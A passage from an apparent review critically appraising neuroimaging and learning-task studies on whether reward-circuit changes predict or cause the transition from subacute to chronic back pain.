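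This distinction seems right, but it depends on what doctors are able to find. *Underlying mechanisms of neuropathic pain* reports that recordings from the nerves of people with fibromyalgia have also revealed abnormal firing, and that some researchers now suspect that chronic pain after nerve injury always starts in the periphery. Even if the periphery were ruled out, learning would not be the only possible explanation. The sensitivity to sound could be a lifelong trait, or a general amplification of sensory signals that expectation did not produce. Willgens also describes a study that found weaker connectivity between the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex in fibromyalgia, whereas patients with lasting back pain had more connections in a network that includes both regions. If learning drives both conditions through this circuit, it affects the circuit differently in each.

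### Where the predictions differ

Each explanation is flexible, but in their simple forms they disagree about what researchers should observe.

| Observation | Standing vulnerability | Continuing input | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans before an injury | already separate the people who will develop chronic pain | need not differ | may differ in how readily people learn from pain |
| Brain scans as pain becomes chronic | the risk factors stay the same | changes follow the pain and reverse when the input stops | changes follow experience and help to maintain the pain |
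| A complete block of the source | no clear prediction | pain stops | pain continues, or stops even though the same signals would not hurt a healthy person |
| Repeated painless experience, with the body unchanged | little lasting effect | little lasting effect | a lasting fall in pain |

Only the learning explanation predicts a lasting benefit from experience alone, so treatment trials can test it even without earlier scans of the patients. Testing for vulnerability requires measurements from before the injury, and *Predicting long-term pain by combining brain imaging, genetics and health questionnaire data* describes such data as scarce. Planned surgery is a practical way to collect them because the date of the injury is known in advance. Researchers could scan patients before the operation, test how they learn from pain and relief, and later block the nerve in those who still have pain.

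## Does accumbens–prefrontal connectivity predict who develops chronic back pain?

Much of the interest in the reward circuit's role in making pain chronic comes from a 2012 study by Baliki, Apkarian and their colleagues at Northwestern. They scanned people with fairly recent back pain and followed them for a year. Those who started with stronger functional connectivity between the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex were more likely to be in pain at the end, and the researchers inferred that the circuit helps cause the transition to chronic pain. The result suits learning theories, but the prediction has to hold in new patients, and to be useful to doctors it also has to improve on what a questionnaire can tell them.

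### The 2012 study

The researchers recruited 120 people with subacute back pain and 31 healthy people. The patients had had pain above 40 on a 100-point scale for less than 16 weeks, after at least a year without back pain. The researchers excluded people with another chronic pain condition, a psychiatric illness or more than mild depression. Patients returned about 7, 29 and 54 weeks after the first visit. In the scanner, they used a finger device to rate the rise and fall of their back pain, as in the later study by Hashmi and colleagues.

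The main analysis included 39 patients. The researchers classed 20 as recovering because their pain had fallen by at least 20% over the year, and the other 19 as persisting. This is a low threshold, since a patient whose pain fell from 60 to 48 counted as recovering but would still have been in enough pain to join the study.

Over the year, total grey matter shrank only in the group whose pain persisted. This group lost grey matter in the accumbens and nearby striatum, the insula, and the left sensorimotor cortex, which handles touch and movement. The two groups had similar grey-matter density in the accumbens at the first scan, so the later loss may well be a result of living with pain.

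At the first scan, the persisting patients already had stronger connectivity between the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex than the recovering patients, and they still had it a year later. Connectivity at the first scan predicted which group a patient would be in after a year with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that if each of the 19 persisting patients is paired with each of the 20 recovering patients, the persisting patient had the higher connectivity in about 315 of the 380 pairs. Connectivity remained the strongest predictor in a model that also included pain and medication. The researchers report similar accuracy in 13 further patients.

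They suggest that the result reflects the aversive teaching signal in their theory, but the patients did no learning task that could test this.

### Timing, unpleasantness and dropout

At the first scan the patients had been in pain for 13 weeks on average, which is about the threshold for chronic pain. Later accounts of the same cohort give about nine weeks, so it is hard to tell how many had already crossed it. As with the anatomical differences that Vachon-Presseau and colleagues found, the first scan came too late to show whether high connectivity predated the pain. In the 2012 study, connectivity therefore predicted which patients would still have back pain a year later, after several weeks of pain, but the study didn't test whether it predicts which new injuries will lead to chronic pain.

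The groups reported similar pain intensity and mood at the first visit, but patients whose pain persisted scored higher on the emotional part of a pain questionnaire. Among these patients, those whose accumbens was connected to more of the brain had higher emotional scores. They were also rating their pain during the scan, so connectivity may partly measure how unpleasant the pain already was. Including pain in the model partly addresses this, but 39 patients are too few to separate several related predictors well.

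By the last visit, 66 of the 120 patients had dropped out or been removed by the researchers. This could bias the results if the patients who left differed from those who stayed. For example, if patients who recovered despite high connectivity were the most likely to stop coming because they felt well, the remaining patients would show a stronger link between connectivity and lasting pain than really exists.

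### How the researchers chose the prefrontal site

The most serious problem with the 0.83 figure is how the researchers chose the two brain sites. They placed the accumbens site where grey matter had changed most over the year. They then searched the whole brain for places where connectivity with that site differed between the persisting and recovering patients, which led them to the medial prefrontal cortex. They measured connectivity between the two sites in a second scan from the first visit and used it to predict each patient's group.

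The true AUC is probably below 0.83, though it is impossible to say by how much. The researchers call the result an unbiased estimate because it comes from a separate scan, but that scan was of the same people. A second scan protects against random noise in the first one, but not against chance differences in who was in the study. Suppose someone takes thousands of body measurements from two groups of 20 people and finds that one group has longer thumbs. Measuring the same thumbs again will confirm the difference, but it may well be absent in the next 40 people.

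This kind of accident is unlikely to explain the whole result. The laboratory's 2010 study had already found unusual connectivity between the same two regions in people with chronic back pain, so the researchers had reason to expect their search to identify these regions.

Even without this bias, 39 patients are too few for a precise estimate. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval around the AUC of 0.83 runs from about 0.70 to 0.96. The 13 further patients were a fairer test because their data weren't used to choose the sites, but such a small group gives an even less precise estimate. If about half of them had persisting pain and the AUC was 0.8, the interval would run from 0.54, which is barely better than guessing, to 1.

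### A second prediction from the same cohort

The Northwestern group made its data public, and other researchers have used them heavily. In *Brain dysconnectivity patterns associated with chronic back pain development*, Wunderlich, Schulz and colleagues (August 2026) studied 46 patients from this cohort, half of whom had recovered after a year by the same 20% criterion. For each patient, they counted any connection between two brain regions as abnormal if it was more than three standard deviations from the average for that connection in 43 healthy people. Each region's score was its number of abnormal connections.

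Wunderlich and colleagues then used these scores in a machine-learning model to predict who would recover. They trained it on 80% of the patients, tested it on the remaining nine or ten, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. With the six most informative regions, the average AUC was 0.87. When they shuffled the patients' outcomes at random 1,000 times, the model did as well only once, so its performance in these 46 people was probably not due to chance.

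How well the model would work in other patients is much less certain. The AUC fell to 0.81 when the researchers trained on 70% of the patients and kept the two outcomes balanced in each split, and to 0.76 when they added age and sex to the model. Adding two such basic variables should not lower the AUC that much, which suggests that the model is unstable with so few patients. The researchers also chose six regions because using more or fewer gave worse predictions, so the test results helped shape the model. They acknowledge that their results may be optimistic and call for validation in an independent cohort.

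They also combined the six regions into a single score. Of the patients whom the score classed as future chronic cases, 82% went on to have chronic pain. But half of this sample developed chronic pain, whereas about a third of patients with acute back pain do. At that lower rate, the score's likelihood ratio of 5 implies that about 71% of the patients it classed as future chronic cases would develop chronic pain, assuming it works as well in new patients as in those whose data were used to create it.

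None of the six regions is the accumbens. Four are in the frontal lobe, one is in the temporal lobe, and one is in the strip of cortex that receives touch signals. The analysis probably could not have found the accumbens. It divided the brain according to the Automated Anatomical Labeling atlas, and Wunderlich and colleagues cite the original 2002 version, which has no separate region for the accumbens. The atlas's makers added one only in the third version. Wunderlich and colleagues point out that the atlas lacks the periaqueductal grey, but they discuss the accumbens as though it had been a candidate that was not selected. If they used the version they cite, their result is not evidence for or against the accumbens, so it is not a failure to replicate the 2012 result, even though it comes from largely the same people.

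### The accumbens in patients at Yale

*Loss of nucleus accumbens low-frequency fluctuations is a signature of chronic pain* (Makary, Polosecki and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar study of new patients at Yale. The researchers recruited 40 people who had had back pain for 6 to 16 weeks and obtained pain reports from 35 of them about a year later, a much higher follow-up rate than in Chicago. They used a stricter criterion for recovery, a 30% fall in pain. By that criterion, 19 patients recovered and 16 did not. The patients rested during the scan and did not rate their pain. Their pain was also milder than that of the Chicago patients, averaging around 30 out of 100.

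Makary and colleagues did not clearly replicate the connectivity result. At the first scan, patients differed from healthy people in how the two parts of the accumbens (its shell and its core) connected with the surrounding tissue, whether or not they later recovered. In patients whose pain persisted, the shell had weaker connectivity than in healthy people with the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, which overlaps with the prefrontal region in the 2012 study, whereas the persisting patients in Chicago had stronger connectivity than healthy people. After a year, the Yale patients with persistent pain differed from the recovered ones in how strongly the shell and core connected with this region, but the researchers could not find the same difference in the Chicago data.

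Makary and colleagues found a possible risk factor in the size of the left accumbens. At the first scan it was smaller in patients whose pain later persisted than in healthy people, and it did not change over the following year. But to predict who develops chronic pain, it would have to differ at the first scan between patients who will recover and patients who won't, and they report a significant difference between those groups only at follow-up. When they measured the accumbens with a second software package, the overall difference between healthy people and patients was no longer significant. The accumbens is so small that measurements from the two packages agree only weakly.

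The Yale and Chicago results also disagree about timing. In Chicago, the accumbens looked normal at first and lost grey matter as the pain continued, whereas at Yale it was already small and stayed the same. The difference between measuring density and measuring volume may explain part of the disagreement, but a small accumbens cannot be both a cause present from the start and a change that came with the pain. In the Chicago data, Makary and colleagues again found a smaller left accumbens at the first scan but no difference at follow-up, which they attribute partly to noisier scans.

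Their most consistent result concerns slow fluctuations in accumbens activity, with cycles of 37 to 100 seconds. These fluctuations were weaker in people with long-standing back pain. In patients with recent pain, they were normal at the first scan, but a year later they were weaker in those whose pain had persisted. Makary and colleagues found the same weakness in chronic patients from Chicago and Cambridge. In follow-up scans of 30 other Chicago patients, the strength of these fluctuations separated persistent from recovered cases with an AUC of 0.75.

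That figure comes from scans taken at the follow-up visit, when the patients already knew whether their backs still hurt. Slow fluctuations are therefore a marker of existing chronic pain and do not predict who will develop it. They do show that the accumbens changes as pain becomes chronic, which is consistent with learning theories, but also with any other theory in which a year of pain affects the brain.

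### Rating pain or lying at rest

One explanation for the conflicting connectivity findings is that patients did different things in the scanner. Park, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Altered resting-state functional connectivity within corticostriatal and subcortical-striatal circuits in chronic pain*, scanned 32 women with fibromyalgia and 37 healthy women at rest. They had preregistered the hypothesis that connectivity between the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex would be abnormal, and they found it was lower in the patients. They then analysed resting scans of 31 people with chronic back pain from the public database and found lower connectivity in them too.

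Park and colleagues note that the patients in the 2010 and 2012 studies were all rating pain or receiving painful heat. They suggest that attending to pain raises the connectivity of this circuit, and that it is lower than normal at rest. A different brain measure gives this some support. Zhang and colleagues describe a connectivity pattern, developed in healthy people with a burning tongue, that closely tracked the intensity of subacute back pain in scans where patients rated their pain, but not at all in scans at rest. In chronic back pain, the pattern tracked intensity at rest but not during rating.

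If Park and colleagues are right, the 2012 predictor reflects a response to thinking about pain more than a fixed property of someone's wiring. It could still be useful, since people whose reward circuit responds strongly when they attend to their pain might well be the ones who go on to learn from it. But their pain might simply be more unpleasant already, which is also the problem with the emotional scores.

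The evidence for lower connectivity at rest also has weaknesses. When Park and colleagues used the exact sites from the 2012 study, the difference in fibromyalgia was no longer significant (p = 0.083). They compared the back pain patients with healthy women scanned at Stanford and Duke, so differences between scanners or between the sexes could have produced that result. They also adjusted for how long people had been in pain, which is awkward when the comparison group has no pain. Makary and colleagues also scanned people at rest and found no difference in accumbens connectivity between 27 people with chronic back pain and 30 healthy people.

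None of these comparisons of chronic patients with healthy people tests whether connectivity predicts who develops chronic pain. High connectivity could put people at risk and then fall over years of living with pain. It had not fallen within a year in the Chicago patients, but Park's patients had been in pain for an average of nine years or more.

### White matter in three cities

White matter has been better tested in new patients. According to Ong and colleagues, an early study of the Chicago cohort found that differences in patients' white matter predicted whether their pain would last another year. These differences also correlated with connectivity between the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex. The study measured fractional anisotropy, which is high where water diffuses mainly in one direction, as it does along well-organized nerve fibres.

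*A multisite validation of brain white matter pathways of resilience* searched for such differences in 28 patients from New Haven. Patients who later recovered had higher anisotropy in part of the right superior longitudinal fasciculus, a large bundle that links the frontal lobe with regions further back in the brain. To test this result, the researchers measured anisotropy at the same place in patients from Mannheim and Chicago.

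| Patients | Minimum fall in pain to count as recovered | Recovered / persisting | AUC at the first scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Haven | 30% after one year | 16 / 12 | the predictor came from these patients |
| Chicago | 30% after one year | 23 / 35 | 0.70 |
| Mannheim | 20% after six months | 28 / 18 | 0.66 |
| Mannheim | 30% after six months | the same 46, regrouped | 0.53 |

This avoids the circularity of the 2012 study, because the researchers did not use data from the Chicago and Mannheim patients to choose the site. A reviewer of *A multisite validation of brain white matter pathways of resilience* said its strength over most earlier work was that it made predictions in unseen data. Using unseen data also makes the figures lower and more believable. The researchers acknowledge that they had access to all three datasets while developing the analysis, which leaves some room for bias.

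The last row of the table shows that the Mannheim result depends on how recovery is defined. Under the 30% criterion, which the researchers used in the other two cities, Mannheim patients whose pain fell by between 20% and 30% move from the recovered group to the persisting group, and the predictor does little better than guessing. Makary and colleagues had a similar problem when they relaxed their criterion to 20%. Only three patients changed groups, but slow fluctuations no longer differed significantly between recovered and persistent cases. A measure that predicts recovery under only one definition may reflect something about a few borderline patients.

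The researchers also trained a model on connections across the whole brain. Its AUC was 0.67 in New Haven patients left out of the training data, but only 0.53 in Mannheim. They attribute the drop to differences in scanners and in the patients recruited. That is plausible, but a clinic's scanner and patients would also differ from those in the study.

The location of the difference gives little support to learning theories, because the right superior longitudinal fasciculus has more to do with attention and with sensing where the body is than with reward. The researchers had also expected a difference in the uncinate fasciculus, a tract between the prefrontal cortex and the limbic system that takes part in learning and memory, but they found none. They suggest that anisotropy may be the wrong measure for that tract, or that the tract has no role in learning from chronic pain. The earlier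 Chicago study found a difference on the left side of the brain, so the two studies also disagree on the location.

The study also cites an earlier experiment in which people with a less excitable somatosensory cortex in the first stage of back pain were more likely to develop chronic pain. In another experiment it cites, responses to reward in the pathway between the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted lasting pain. This second result is closer to a replication of the 2012 study because a different laboratory examined the same pathway, though it did so during a reward task and not while patients rated their pain.

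Many of these studies share patients, which makes it easy to overcount the evidence. The Chicago cohort provided the 2012 result, the shift that Hashmi and colleagues found, the anatomical risk factors of Vachon-Presseau and colleagues, the early white-matter predictor and all of Wunderlich and colleagues' patients. It also served as a test sample for both Makary and colleagues and the three-city study. The Yale and New Haven patients probably overlap, since the two studies recruited in the same city with almost the same criteria and shared a senior researcher.

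### Scans and questionnaires

No measure in these studies is ready for use with patients. When the first version of the three-city study appeared as *Brain white matter pathways of resilience to chronic back pain*, the editors of the journal eLife called its evidence incomplete and its clinical relevance overstated. They judged the final version convincing but still considered the sample limited.

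An AUC is easier to relate to clinical practice when it is converted into numbers of patients. Suppose 300 people with recent back pain take a test, and 100 of them will develop chronic pain. Assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, and that doctors set the cut-off so that the test is equally accurate in both.

| Test | AUC | Future chronic cases flagged, out of 100 | Others flagged by mistake, out of 200 | Share of flagged patients who develop chronic pain |
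|---|---|---|---|---|
| White matter, Mannheim, 30% criterion | 0.53 | 52 | 96 | 35% |
| White matter, Chicago | 0.70 | 64 | 71 | 47% |
| Questionnaire, best result | 0.73 | 67 | 66 | 50% |
| Accumbens–prefrontal connectivity, 2012 | 0.83 | 75 | 50 | 60% |

A doctor who predicted chronic pain for every patient would be right 33% of the time. The white-matter scan raises this to 47% at best. The short screening questionnaire in Stevans and colleagues' study did about as well, at 49%.

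The questionnaire in the table comes from a UK Biobank study cited in the three-city study. It covers sleep, mood, stress, neuroticism and body weight, and its AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.73. The UK Biobank study included many kinds of pain, so the comparison with brain scans of back pain patients is only approximate. The connectivity figure is the most likely to be lower in new patients.

A comparison within the same patients would be better, and the Mannheim data allow a rough one. Most of these patients also filled in the Örebro Musculoskeletal Pain Questionnaire, which doctors use to identify people at risk of lasting pain. Patients whose pain persisted had scored an average of 69.7, against 63.6 for those who recovered, and the difference was not significant. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59. The scan did somewhat better under the 20% criterion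 (0.66), but with 46 patients the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers do not report whether the scan and the questionnaire together predicted better than the questionnaire alone. They would have to for the scan to be worth using, because the questionnaire costs almost nothing.

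## Do people who develop chronic pain learn differently?

Connectivity between the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex is only indirect evidence about learning, since two regions can be highly connected in someone who is learning nothing. A more direct test is to give people with recent back pain a learning task and see whether the results predict who will be in pain months later. If chronic pain is learned, people at risk should learn differently, most plausibly faster from pain and slower from its absence. But most studies of learning and reward compare healthy people with people who already have chronic pain, so any difference may be an effect of the pain.

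### Responses to reward in people with recent back pain

In *Corticostriatal circuits in the transition to chronic back pain*, Löffler, Levine and colleagues (2022) scanned 50 people with subacute back pain during a reward task and followed them for six months. They gave the same task to 29 people with chronic back pain and 29 healthy people. *Reward learning in the development and maintenance of chronic back pain*, a commentary on the study by Zhang and Hu (2022), reports that participants responded as fast as they could to coloured arrows. Some arrows signalled a chance to win money and others a chance of pain relief. The reward came half the time, so getting it was better than expected and not getting it was worse.

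The researchers measured persistence as the percentage change in pain severity over the six months. The prefrontal results concern the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex.

| Moment | Recent back pain: what went with persistence | Chronic back pain, compared with healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow signals money | no link with the prefrontal response | stronger prefrontal response |
| Money arrives | stronger response in the left accumbens | weaker prefrontal response, stronger connectivity between it and the left accumbens |
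| Money does not arrive | stronger response in the left accumbens, stronger connectivity between the right accumbens and prefrontal cortex | no difference reported |
| Arrow signals relief | a different pattern of activity in the right accumbens | no difference reported |
| Rest | connectivity between the left accumbens and prefrontal cortex predicted persistence | no significant difference |

Löffler and colleagues conclude that prediction errors in the accumbens predict who develops chronic pain. Their study is the closest to a direct test of the learning theories in people, and it comes from a different laboratory than the 2012 connectivity study. But it is doubtful that the accumbens response was a prediction error in the sense the theories need. If a win is worth 1 and comes half the time, the expected value settles at about 0.5. A win then produces an error of +0.5 and a missed win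 an error of −0.5. People with stronger prediction errors should therefore have higher accumbens activity than other people after a win and lower activity after a missed win. According to Zhang and Hu, patients whose pain persisted had higher activity after both, which looks more like a strong reaction to any outcome than a strong prediction error.

The task also gave participants little to learn. Because the chance of reward was fixed at 50%, fast and slow learners would end up with much the same expectation, so the result concerns how the brain responds to outcomes, not how quickly people learn from them. The clearest results involved money rather than pain relief. If relief from back pain teaches people habits that keep the pain going, responses to relief should have been a better predictor than responses to money, but the only reported result for relief came from a pattern analysis of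 brain activity before the outcome.

Löffler and colleagues propose a different process for established pain. They suggest that people whose pain is becoming chronic are still exploring what brings reward, while people with chronic pain rely on what they have already learned and so respond more to the signal than to the outcome. The data fit this idea, but the study did not test it, because the researchers did not scan the first group again. Nobody knows whether the patients whose pain persisted went on to develop the prefrontal pattern. Brain responses in the chronic group also did not predict pain severity.

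### How much the six-month study can establish

As in the 2012 connectivity study, patients had already been in pain for weeks when they were scanned. Löffler's study is probably part of a Mannheim project whose patients had been in pain for 7 to 12 weeks when they enrolled. Those weeks of pain could have made the accumbens more reactive, especially in people whose pain was more persistent.

The sample is also small. In 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size can detect a weaker relationship only when chance exaggerates it. The Mannheim researchers planned to recruit 200 patients, expecting about 40 of them to develop chronic pain, but recruited only 92 (Zhang, Löffler and colleagues, 2025, *Hypervigilance to Pain May Predict the Transition from Subacute to Chronic Back Pain*).

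That later study followed 75 of the patients and used questionnaires instead of scans. People who said they paid close attention to their pain had more severe pain six months later, even after the researchers adjusted for its starting severity (a standardized effect of 0.25). Attention also predicted how much their pain interfered with daily life (0.33). The Örebro questionnaire no longer predicted severity after the adjustment for starting pain. Any measure of learning should also have to predict later pain after this adjustment, because people in more pain at the start tend to be in more pain later.

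Attention to pain predicts chronic pain, but it is unclear whether this supports the learning theories. People who monitor their backs closely have more painful events to learn from, but they may also simply notice and report more pain. The strong accumbens response to every outcome could likewise reflect general vigilance.

### Smoking and the reward circuit

Smoking also involves learning from reward, so it offers another way to study the circuit over time. *Smoking increases risk of pain chronification through shared corticostriatal circuitry* (2014) enrolled 160 people with subacute back pain, but only 68 completed the year. By the 20% criterion also used in the 2012 connectivity study, 31 recovered and 37 did not. Smokers were more likely to have persistent pain, although their pain was no more intense.

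Smoking status alone predicted with an accuracy of 0.62 whether patients' pain would persist. If accuracy here means the share of patients classified correctly, that is 42 of the 68, compared with 37 if persistent pain had been predicted for everyone. Adding medication use and the emotional qualities of the pain raised the accuracy to 0.82.

The researchers' main claim is that smoking raises the risk of chronic pain by strengthening connectivity between the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which tests whether the link between two variables disappears after controlling for a third. For example, smoking might correlate 0.4 with connectivity, and connectivity 0.5 with later pain. If smoking raises connectivity and connectivity raises the risk of pain, smoking should correlate 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 with pain. But the correlation would also be 0.2,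 and the mediation analysis would give the same result, if some people had high connectivity to begin with and this made them more likely both to smoke and to develop chronic pain.

The drop in connectivity among patients who stopped smoking is better evidence that smoking strengthens the circuit, because a fixed trait would not be expected to change. But people choose to quit, and they often change other things in their lives at the same time. Even if smoking does strengthen the circuit, the study included no learning task, so it cannot show that smokers differ in how they learn from pain.

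### Sensitivity to punishment

The theories make a clearer prediction about punishment than about reward. People who learn a lot from bad outcomes should be quick to decide that bending is dangerous. *Enhanced behavioural and neural sensitivity to punishments in chronic pain and fatigue* (Mancini, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 29 people with inflammatory arthritis and 28 healthy people. On each of 240 trials, participants chose one of four boxes, which could win them £1, lose them £1, both or neither. The chances of winning and losing drifted separately for each box, so participants had to keep learning about both.

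Losses had more influence on the patients' choices. Prediction errors for losses also produced more activity in several brain regions, including the right posterior insula and the putamen, though the accumbens was not among those reported. Mancini and colleagues call the study exploratory.

Their model makes it hard to say whether the patients learned faster or cared more. It has a learning rate and a separate sensitivity to punishment:

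error = sensitivity × (outcome − expected value)

new expected value = expected value + learning rate × error

In these equations, sensitivity and learning rate only appear multiplied together, so someone with a sensitivity of 2 and a learning rate of 0.2 would behave exactly like someone with a sensitivity of 1 and a learning rate of 0.4. Models of this kind more often apply sensitivity to the outcome alone, so that a £1 loss counts as £2, which separates the two. Either way, a loss had more effect on what patients did next than on what healthy people did next.

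Mancini and colleagues point out that this fits the fear-avoidance model, but it may well be an effect of the disease. If, as they argue, an injured animal benefits from being more careful about every kind of threat, anyone with inflamed joints should become more sensitive to losses. *A Neurocomputational Account of How Inflammation Enhances Sensitivity to Punishments Versus Rewards* reports experimental evidence that inflammation has this effect. People received a vaccine that causes inflammation in one session and a placebo in another. After the vaccine, their choices shifted away from seeking rewards and towards avoiding punishments (p = 0.029), though neither change was significant on its own.

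Fatigue is even harder to separate from pain, because the researchers recruited patients with active disease or high fatigue and healthy people with neither. The groups also differed in sex, with women making up 27 of the 29 patients and 18 of the 28 healthy people. Because arthritis keeps causing joint pain, these patients are poorly suited to testing whether learning sustains pain after the body has healed.

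### Gambling, habits and effort

Three studies of chronic back pain used money or food. In *Risky monetary behavior in chronic back pain* (Berger, Baria and colleagues, 2014), participants accepted or refused gambles in which they could win one amount or lose another. As the possible win grew, patients' willingness to gamble rose about 23% more steeply than healthy people's. The two groups responded similarly to possible losses. A general sensitivity to punishment would predict a stronger response in patients, although patients with arthritis may differ from those with back pain.

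Brain activity during the gambles did not differ between the groups. The researchers then looked at scans taken at rest, in which patients' accumbens grouped more with the hippocampus and amygdala and less with frontal regions. Weaker links between the accumbens and frontal regions were associated with a stronger response to possible wins. The researchers rule out pain during the task as an explanation because pain that day did not correlate with the response to wins (r = 0.058, p = 0.882). Those figures imply a sample of about nine people, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

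In *Brain-behaviour correlates of habitual motivation in chronic back pain*, Nees, Ruttorf and colleagues (2020) studied how learned signals affect behaviour. Thirty patients and 30 healthy people learned to press buttons for pictures of food they liked, and separately learned that certain abstract patterns went with the same pictures. When a pattern later appeared, it drew patients towards the matching button less than it drew healthy people, especially if the patients found the pattern less pleasant. The patients' hippocampus also responded more.

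The study excluded anyone who did not come to like the patterns, which left out people who had failed to learn the association. It therefore shows a difference in how patients use what they have learned, not in whether they learn it. Patients had been off psychotropic medication for at least four weeks, which removes one common confound. But some of the statistics are inconsistent. For the comparison involving less pleasant patterns, Nees and colleagues report an F value of 33, which would arise by chance less than once in a million, alongside a p value of 0.031.

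In the largest of these studies, *Loss of effort in chronic low-back pain patients* (Alldritt, Jammoul and colleagues, 2025), 82 patients and 43 healthy people repeatedly chose between an easy button-pressing task worth $1 and a hard one worth $1.24 to $4.30. Each time, they knew whether their chance of being paid was 12%, 50% or 88%. Patients chose the hard task less often than healthy people, mainly when the chance of payment was 50% or 88%.

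Alldritt and colleagues also fitted a model in which effort reduces the value of a reward:

value = reward × probability^h − k × effort

Here k is how much the person minds effort, and h is how strongly the odds affect their choice. Effort is 1 for the hard task and 0.3 for the easy one. For example, if the hard task offers a 50% chance of $4 and h is 1, someone with a k of 1 values the hard task at 1 and the easy one at 0.2, so they choose the hard one. Someone with a k of 3 values them at −1 and −0.4, so they choose the easy one. Patients had a higher k on average (3.30 compared with 2.57), but neither this difference nor the difference in h was significant. Among patients, k rose slightly with pain intensity (a correlation of 0.24).

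The data only partly support Alldritt and colleagues' claim that depressive symptoms do not explain the patients' choices. When they included depression scores in the analysis, the overall difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.61), but patients still responded less to better odds. The researchers had excluded people with severe depression and people taking opioids, so opioids cannot account for the result. Opioid use may matter in other studies, since *Apparent Effects of Opioid Use on Neural Responses to Reward in Chronic Pain* links it to how the brain responds to reward.

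Depression does not necessarily distort every kind of learning. *Aberrant insula activity to negative and reduced learning from positive feedback* (2026) found that depressed and healthy people learned at similar rates when they received feedback about their own performance. Studies of effort should still measure depression, because it clearly makes a difference there.

The three sets of results fit a pattern in which patients may respond normally, or even strongly, to large rewards but neglect small ones. In the effort study, patients' willingness to work rose faster than healthy people's as the reward grew, and the gambling study found a similar pattern. In the food study, patients' response dropped when the signal was less appealing. Neglecting small rewards would be a change in motivation, and it could affect whether someone keeps up with tedious exercises. But the gambling and effort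 tasks state the odds or the stakes in advance, so participants don't have to learn anything to do them.

### Whether the difference comes before the pain

At least one change in how patients respond to reward seems to come after pain becomes chronic. *Chronic pain precedes disrupted eating behavior in low-back pain patients* (Lin, De Araujo and colleagues, 2022) compared eating before and after back pain became chronic, and also tested patients whose pain went away. As the title indicates, eating was disrupted after the pain became chronic. If other changes in reward follow the same order, studies of people with established pain mostly describe how pain affects motivation.

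Alldritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which brief pain made healthy people more motivated to win money. Distraction by pain is therefore unlikely to explain low effort, but years of pain, poor sleep and less activity remain plausible explanations.

The best case that people learn differently before they develop chronic pain comes from Scarlatti, Dormegny-Jeanjean and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic pain is linked to a resting-state neural archetype that optimizes learning from punishments*. They used resting brain scans of 892 people from the general population to identify three extreme types of brain organization, each associated with a different cognitive strategy, one of which was learning well from punishment. Scans of 76 people with subacute back pain and 30 with chronic back pain fell close to the punishment-learning type, and patients whose scans were closer to it had more severe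 pain.

The subacute and chronic groups both had scans resembling those of good punishment learners, so this pattern probably doesn't take years of pain to develop. The researchers suggest that it is a trait that makes people susceptible to chronic pain. But even the subacute patients were already in pain, and comparing them with the general population does not show which of them would recover. If most people with back pain have the pattern, including those who recover, it cannot explain why only some develop chronic pain. The researchers also inferred behaviour from brain organization, and a patient with this pattern may not actually be good at learning from punishment.

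### Learning about money and learning about pain

Researchers use money because they can give it and take it away precisely without harming anyone. But the theories concern pain, and the brain may not treat the two alike. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain during human pain-avoidance learning* examined what happens when people expect pain and it doesn't come. Activity increased in frontal and parietal regions, perhaps because people were checking that the pain wasn't coming. The lower striatum didn't respond, although it should have if avoiding pain worked like winning money. Someone's accumbens response to missing out on £1 may therefore reveal little about how they learn from bending without pain.

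Relief from pain that has already started is closer to a reward. In the heated-forearm experiments, activity in the striatum did follow prediction errors about relief. Desch (2023), in *Psychobiological mechanisms of endogenous pain modulation by pain relief as reward*, extended this approach to chronic pain patients and reports that their learning from relief is altered. This approach fits the theory better than a gambling task does, but these patients were already in chronic pain.

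The prediction theory specifically requires that patients fail to revise an expectation of pain when it turns out to be wrong. The patients with back pain who repeatedly bent and straightened a knee did revise theirs, after one round. *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception* found that healthy people changed what they expected from a cue even though the experimenters had told them it was always accurate. A patient who kept believing a discredited cue would therefore be unusual, but establishing that would require comparing patients with healthy people on the same task.

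An experiment with healthy volunteers suggests why even that comparison could mislead. *Investigating the Influence of Experimentally Induced Secondary Hyperalgesia on Pain Prediction Error* (2025) used electrical stimulation to make an area of skin more sensitive and virtual reality to manipulate how much pain people expected. As the volunteers learned, their prediction errors shrank towards zero on normal skin but persisted on sensitized skin. This finding was exploratory, and the sensitized skin also hurt more, so the intensity of the pain may explain it. But these volunteers had no history of faulty learning. If a few minutes of stimulation can produce persistent errors, a patient with an over-responsive spinal cord could show them too. The failure to update would then be a result of the sensitization rather than the cause of the pain.

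## What happens when the circuit is changed

Brain scans and learning tasks do not settle whether the reward circuit makes pain last or lasting pain alters the circuit. Experiments that change the circuit can help, though some support much stronger claims than others. If pain falls while researchers stimulate the circuit, this shows only that the circuit can reduce pain, as a painkiller can. To show that the circuit maintains chronic pain, researchers would have to undo a change in it and find that the pain stayed away afterwards. To show that it turns acute pain chronic, they would have to alter it soon after an injury and find that the change affected how long the pain lasted.

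### Driving the pathway in rats

Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Activation of Corticostriatal Circuitry Relieves Chronic Neuropathic Pain*, cut two of the three branches of the sciatic nerve in one leg of male rats, a permanent injury that left the paw hypersensitive to light touch and cold. They also used optogenetics to activate neurons in the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's medial prefrontal cortex. A virus put a light-sensitive protein into these neurons, and pulses of blue light through an implanted fibre then made them fire.

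Two weeks after the injury, stimulating the prelimbic cortex eliminated the hypersensitivity to touch and cold. Shining light on the neurons' endings in the core (inner part) of the accumbens also reduced it. When the researchers blocked excitatory signals in the core with a drug, stimulating the cortex gave less relief. This suggests that much of the relief depended on the accumbens, although the drug blocked excitatory signals from every source, not only the prefrontal cortex.

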